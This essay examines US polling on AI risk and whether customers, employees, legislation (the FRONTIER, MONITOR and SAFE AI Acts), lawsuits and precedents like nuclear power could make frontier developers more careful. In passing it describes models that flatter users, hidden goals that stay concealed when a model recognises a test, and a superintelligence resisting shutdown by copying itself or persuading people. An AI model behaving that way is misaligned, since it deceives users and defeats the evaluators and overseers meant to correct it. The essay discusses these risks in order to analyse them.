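Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* warns that few surveys have asked the same questions about AI for long enough to show a trend. Gallup's survey is one of the exceptions. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. Opinion in 2026 was therefore close to its 2023 level, although comparing only the last two years would suggest a rapid loss of confidence.

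In 2026, 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the past year but remains above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

Concern about extinction has changed more, and almost entirely among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

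The warnings in September seem to have had little effect on more general attitudes. Quinnipiac found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. AP-NORC's 64% on the pace of development was also close to Pew's February result, although the two pollsters offered different answer options. Many people had probably made up their minds before AI executives started calling for a slowdown. About half of the adults in Public First's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing.

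### Differences by party and age

Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, but polls differ on the size of the gap between the parties. In September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. In late May, YouGov found 71% and 66%. In Public First's poll, 58% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

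Democrats and Republicans are closer on basic safeguards than on competition. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch, and their support for a formal safety review differed by no more than two points. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. A proposal to make AI safer may therefore win support from both parties until opponents argue that it would help China.

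AI is still less partisan than most issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump on each of eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy.

Surveys conflict on whether younger or older adults are more concerned about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern outweighed excitement for 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% of those aged 65 and over. But Fortune reported that adults under 30 in the AP-NORC poll were more concerned than those aged 60 and over. In Gallup's survey, 47% of adults under 30 said AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. In 2023, 30% of adults under 30 had said so.

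Part of the difference may come from the questions. Young people could be more excited about AI and also more aware of its harms, which would make them look relaxed in one survey and worried in another. The AI Policy Institute also surveyed only likely voters, and young people who are likely to vote may differ from those who are not. It recruited respondents through online panels that anyone could join, and some of its age groups contained only about 200 people.

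Expectations about jobs probably explain much of the recent change among young adults. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. They are also much less interested than older adults in the race with China. Pew found that 26% of young adults thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of people aged 65 and over.

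A person's age and politics are weak predictors of how worried they are about AI. In a study of 16 concerns about AI, Clearer Thinking found that its statistical model, which included demographic traits, explained only 8% of the differences in overall concern. Politics had no significant effect. Using AI does not seem to reassure people. In YouGov's survey of extinction threats, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

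### Whether the rest of the world is equally cautious

All of these results come from the United States, so they don't show whether people elsewhere, including in China, India and Europe, also think AI is developing too fast. Chinese opinion matters particularly because a slowdown that excluded China might not last. To compare countries fairly, pollsters would need to ask the same question, with the same answer options, in each country at about the same time. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, changing one alternative moved support for a ban by 42 points among Americans, so a gap between two countries that had answered different questions would be very weak evidence that their opinions differ.

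## Whether a cautious public would lower the risk

Public caution lowers the risk only if it changes what developers do. When several companies sell similar models, customers can easily leave a careless one, so each company has a reason to be careful. A lone provider would keep most of its customers whatever it did. People who distrust every provider can vote for laws that apply to all of them, and the later superintelligence arrives, the more likely those laws are to be in force by then. If customers and voters both punished carelessness, a developer would gain much less by neglecting safety.

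In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can take only enough precautions for a 30% chance of building a safe AI without letting a rival overtake it. If customers rewarded careful developers enough to make up half the speed lost to precautions, a rival would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the same leader could raise that chance to 60%. But this would work only if customers rewarded the precautions that actually prevent a catastrophe.

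### What people buy

Americans are using AI more even though most think it is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question slightly in between. About a quarter used them every day. In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12% of adults held that view and used chatbots anyway. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, yet people under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

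It can make sense for someone to keep using a chatbot while supporting a law that would slow down all developers, because giving up the chatbot would deprive them of a useful tool and barely change the developer's revenue. Sales are therefore a poor guide to what people want from AI policy, and people's general unease puts little commercial pressure on developers.

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails and make purchases, on 8 September, the same month that public warnings about AI multiplied. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent within about six weeks. A quarter of them used it daily, and the average purchase was over $200. Letting software spend money takes more trust than asking it a question, so the warnings evidently did not prevent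 a successful launch.

But 10 million is only about 3% of the adults in those two countries, so nearly everyone worried about AI could have stayed away. Setting up an agent is also easier than relying on one. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week.

People also use a lot of AI that they did not choose. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots at work, where the employer often picks the provider. Large employers could put more pressure on developers than individuals can, since they buy more and can demand test results before signing a contract.

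### Whether customers can recognise a misaligned model

Customers notice when a model writes code that doesn't work, but they are much worse at noticing when it tells them what they want to hear, and they often prefer that it does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 leading models and human advisers responded to people describing their own behaviour. The models endorsed what people had done about 50% more often than the humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives, those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

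Developers can train models on this preference. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that praised almost anything users wrote. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. Users who tried the new version before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

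OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, after users publicly mocked the model's flattery, so customers can correct flattery when it becomes ridiculous. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model a few months later, many users protested, and the company quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. A company whose model flatters users more mildly could win customers from a more honest competitor, so more providers might make this form of misalignment more common.

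Flattery is a minor fault compared with a hidden goal, which customers have almost no chance of detecting. Experts also have trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute thinks that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Independent ratings could help customers, as crash tests help car buyers. But if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, the ratings would favour the models best at recognising tests.

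Customers have even less influence over models that a company uses only internally. Their payments help fund those models, but switching developers just moves the money to another company. The industry's total research budget shrinks only if people stop paying altogether.

### Working for a developer, or leaving it

Employees see more of a developer's work than customers do, and they are hard to replace. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board reinstated him within five days. The episode shows that staff could overrule a frontier developer's board, although they were not demanding more caution.

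Employees have sometimes used this power to end their company's work on a project. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. This is the likely result of such protests whenever another capable company is willing to take over.

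A worried researcher can more easily leave a developer without leaving the field if there are several developers. Amodei's claim that recruits can push other companies towards better practices also applies only if there are other companies. But cautious people who leave a careless developer lose their influence over its models, and they may start a new competitor. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety.

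Employees would lose much of their leverage once AI could do their jobs. If a strike by 1,000 researchers would stop 90% of a company's research today, the same strike would stop only 10% after AI had taken over 90% of the work. Staff who plan to refuse dangerous work therefore have more leverage before takeoff than near the end of it, when the work is likely to be most dangerous.

### How closely policy follows opinion

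Voters can influence how developers use models that customers never see, because a law can cover internal use. But public support is often not enough to pass a law. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 survey questions about policy changes with what the federal government did over the following four years. When 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it about 43% of the time. Once the paper accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, those of average citizens had almost no separate effect.

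Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. On this reading, the larger obstacle is that policy is hard to change at all. If the 43% chance over four years reflected an equal chance of passing each year, a change with 80% support would have only a 13% chance of passing in the first year and about 25% within two.

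Those are averages for ordinary issues, and AI may be different. Lax and Phillips (2012) found in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on issues that got more attention. Few voters treated AI as a leading issue before September. The recent history of AI bills suggests that attention makes a difference.

A bipartisan draft in June would have blocked states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Only 16% of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey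 wanted to bar states from regulating AI. By December, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

The politicians may have been reacting to the summer's accidents and to industry warnings as much as to voters. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September. Rewriting a draft is also much easier than passing it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

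### Three American proposals and the British position

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | How the government could control release | Limits on the pace of development |
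|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | It could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | None directly |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow and on the inputs to development |

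Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with misalignment. It would cover models before a company used them internally, and it would let the government require meaningful human oversight, a requirement that Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also impose civil penalties and let states go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

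AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws should make failures easier to notice, but publishing a safety plan does not slow developers down.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement on AI before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check them, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, will adopt these principles as a "Manchester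 Compact".

That order makes sense if the danger comes mainly from developers outside Britain, since a British law could not stop a model trained in Texas or Shanghai. It also makes Britain's response depend on other governments, and President Trump rejects the global rules that Burnham is seeking, according to *Rise to this moment* (Stan, 2026). Still, a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows Burnham reading to MPs from a letter by the AI Security Institute, which warned, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

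### Whether the laws could arrive in time

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The table gives the earliest plausible dates, assuming for the sake of argument that the president signed it that January.

| Date | Political step |
|---|---|
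| 31 December 2026 | White House deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors |
| Early 2027 | The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act |
| During 2027 | The G20 could agree on the Manchester Compact |
| July 2028 | Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect |
| January 2029 | The next American president takes office |

The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it does, most of the act would take effect at least six months too late. If AGI arrives in late 2028 or 2029, as Hassabis forecasts, the act would take effect just in time, but inspectors would have little experience. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, the 18-month wait hardly matters, because Congress would have time to pass a weak law, learn from its failures and replace it.

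The emergency power is therefore the most important part of the act if the timeline is short. The Commerce Secretary could use it almost at once, but would have to recognise the danger without the standards and embedded evaluators that come later. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with evaluators while the regulator worked on detailed standards.

Politics could add much more than 18 months. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. The next presidential election is in November 2028. By Christiano's estimate, superintelligence has a substantial chance of arriving before then if developers do not slow down.

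### What courts could do

A court can act without waiting for Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

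A full trial and appeals could take years, but a judge could order a temporary halt within months if the plaintiffs showed that they were likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Extinction would be irreparable, but it would be harder to prove that a particular company's next model is likely to cause it. Under California's main law on unfair competition, a private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A judge might well leave such a large question to elected politicians.

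The suit could still help if it forced companies to hand over internal documents about risks. It could also discourage executives from warning the public, since the plaintiffs are using such warnings against them.

Lawsuits for damages make carelessness expensive instead of forbidding development. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would give them a reason to prevent accidents such as a model breaking into another company's computers. Liability is a much weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. If a company worth $1 trillion caused an accident that cost the world $10 trillion, it could pay for only a tenth of the harm, and nobody could collect damages after a permanent AI takeover.

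### Nuclear power and social media

Public caution has stopped a technology before, at least within one country. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s and then held a referendum on whether to switch it on. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the following month, and the plant never ran. Fear of nuclear power and opposition to the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, both contributed to the result, since Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost.

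Germany's phase-out of nuclear power took longer. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, but in 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's reactors. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, it reversed course within months and closed the oldest ones. The accident quickly turned a long-standing opinion into law, but the last three reactors did not close until April 2023, twelve years later.

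Social media is the less encouraging precedent. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) counts it among the cases in which Congress left technology companies to regulate themselves. In July 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms responsible for protecting children from certain harms. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended without a House vote on it. By then social media had been part of most teenagers' lives for over a decade.

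Frontier AI resembles each of these in some ways. Training a leading model requires enormous data centres, which a government can find and inspect almost as easily as a power station. But once a company has trained the model, it can reach millions of users within weeks, and they may resist losing it. Opponents of Zwentendorf did not have to persuade people to give up something they already used. This suggests that public caution is most likely to work before a company trains or releases a model.

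Austria's ban also did not protect it from accidents elsewhere. The Czech Republic later opened a nuclear power station at Temelín, near the border, despite Austrian protests. A country that chose not to build superintelligence would likewise be exposed to a misaligned one built elsewhere, and the consequences would spread much further than fallout.

### How caution could make things worse

A cautious public could shift development towards less careful developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful developers have a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if they do, and careless ones have a 10% chance, with a 40% risk. The overall risk is 22%. If a new law halves the careful developers' risk to 10% but slows them so much that the careless ones become equally likely to finish first, the overall risk rises to 25%. In this example, the law helps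 only if it keeps the careless developers' chance of finishing first below 40%.

The same thing can happen between companies. A developer that publishes its models' faults gives customers more reasons to leave, and journalists and plaintiffs more to quote, than one that keeps quiet. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Redactions may have good security reasons, but a public that punishes bad news without demanding disclosure from every developer will hear less of it. Mandatory reporting would reduce this.

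Voters may also reward safeguards that are easy to picture. An off switch is extremely popular, and in September *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a Senate proposal for one. A switch would be useful for today's models. A superintelligence might resist shutdown by copying itself elsewhere or persuading someone not to press the switch, and requiring a switch by law would not give developers a way to prevent that. If a developer can afford ten safety engineers and needs eight of them to build the switch the law requires, two are left to work on the harder problem.

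Local campaigns against data centres have a similar weakness. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area. A builder blocked in one county may just go to another, or abroad. Enough local bans could slow development by making computing power scarce, but nothing would ensure that the extra time went to safety research.

Public pressure for action can produce a law that protects companies from stricter rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Hashim also worried that Congress would pass it, consider the matter settled and lose interest. The law that Amodei outlined six weeks later was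 much stricter. Either proposal would satisfy a general demand for regulation, so a public that asks only for "safety standards" leaves most of the important choices to whoever writes the bill.

### What rivals add and what time adds

Customers have a choice only if there are at least two providers, and a third or fourth helps mainly if customers can see how it differs. Employees also benefit from having other employers to move to. Both groups can act within weeks because neither needs a new law, but they have the least influence over models' hidden goals and over models used only inside the company.

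Voters and courts can restrict those models, but they need time, and having more developers does not clearly help them. A single provider would be easier to inspect, although it might also become powerful enough to resist inspection. If there are several, a law has to bind them all, but companies that disagree about regulation may weaken each other's lobbying. Open-weight models are especially hard for courts to control because an order against the developer would not remove copies that other people already run.

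Competition between developers could also leave voters less time to act, even if it gives customers more choice. In Gan's main example, which uses illustrative numbers only, extra developers shorten takeoff from 69 months to as little as 15. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the day takeoff began, most of it would take effect 18 months later. That would be 51 months before the end of takeoff with one developer and ten months before the end with two. With three developers, it would take effect on the last day of takeoff, and with five, three months after takeoff ended.

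A longer timeline would not help if people used the extra years to become dependent on AI and lost political influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues expect. Voters who want limits on AI would therefore be in a stronger position if they got those limits while most people could still manage without AI.
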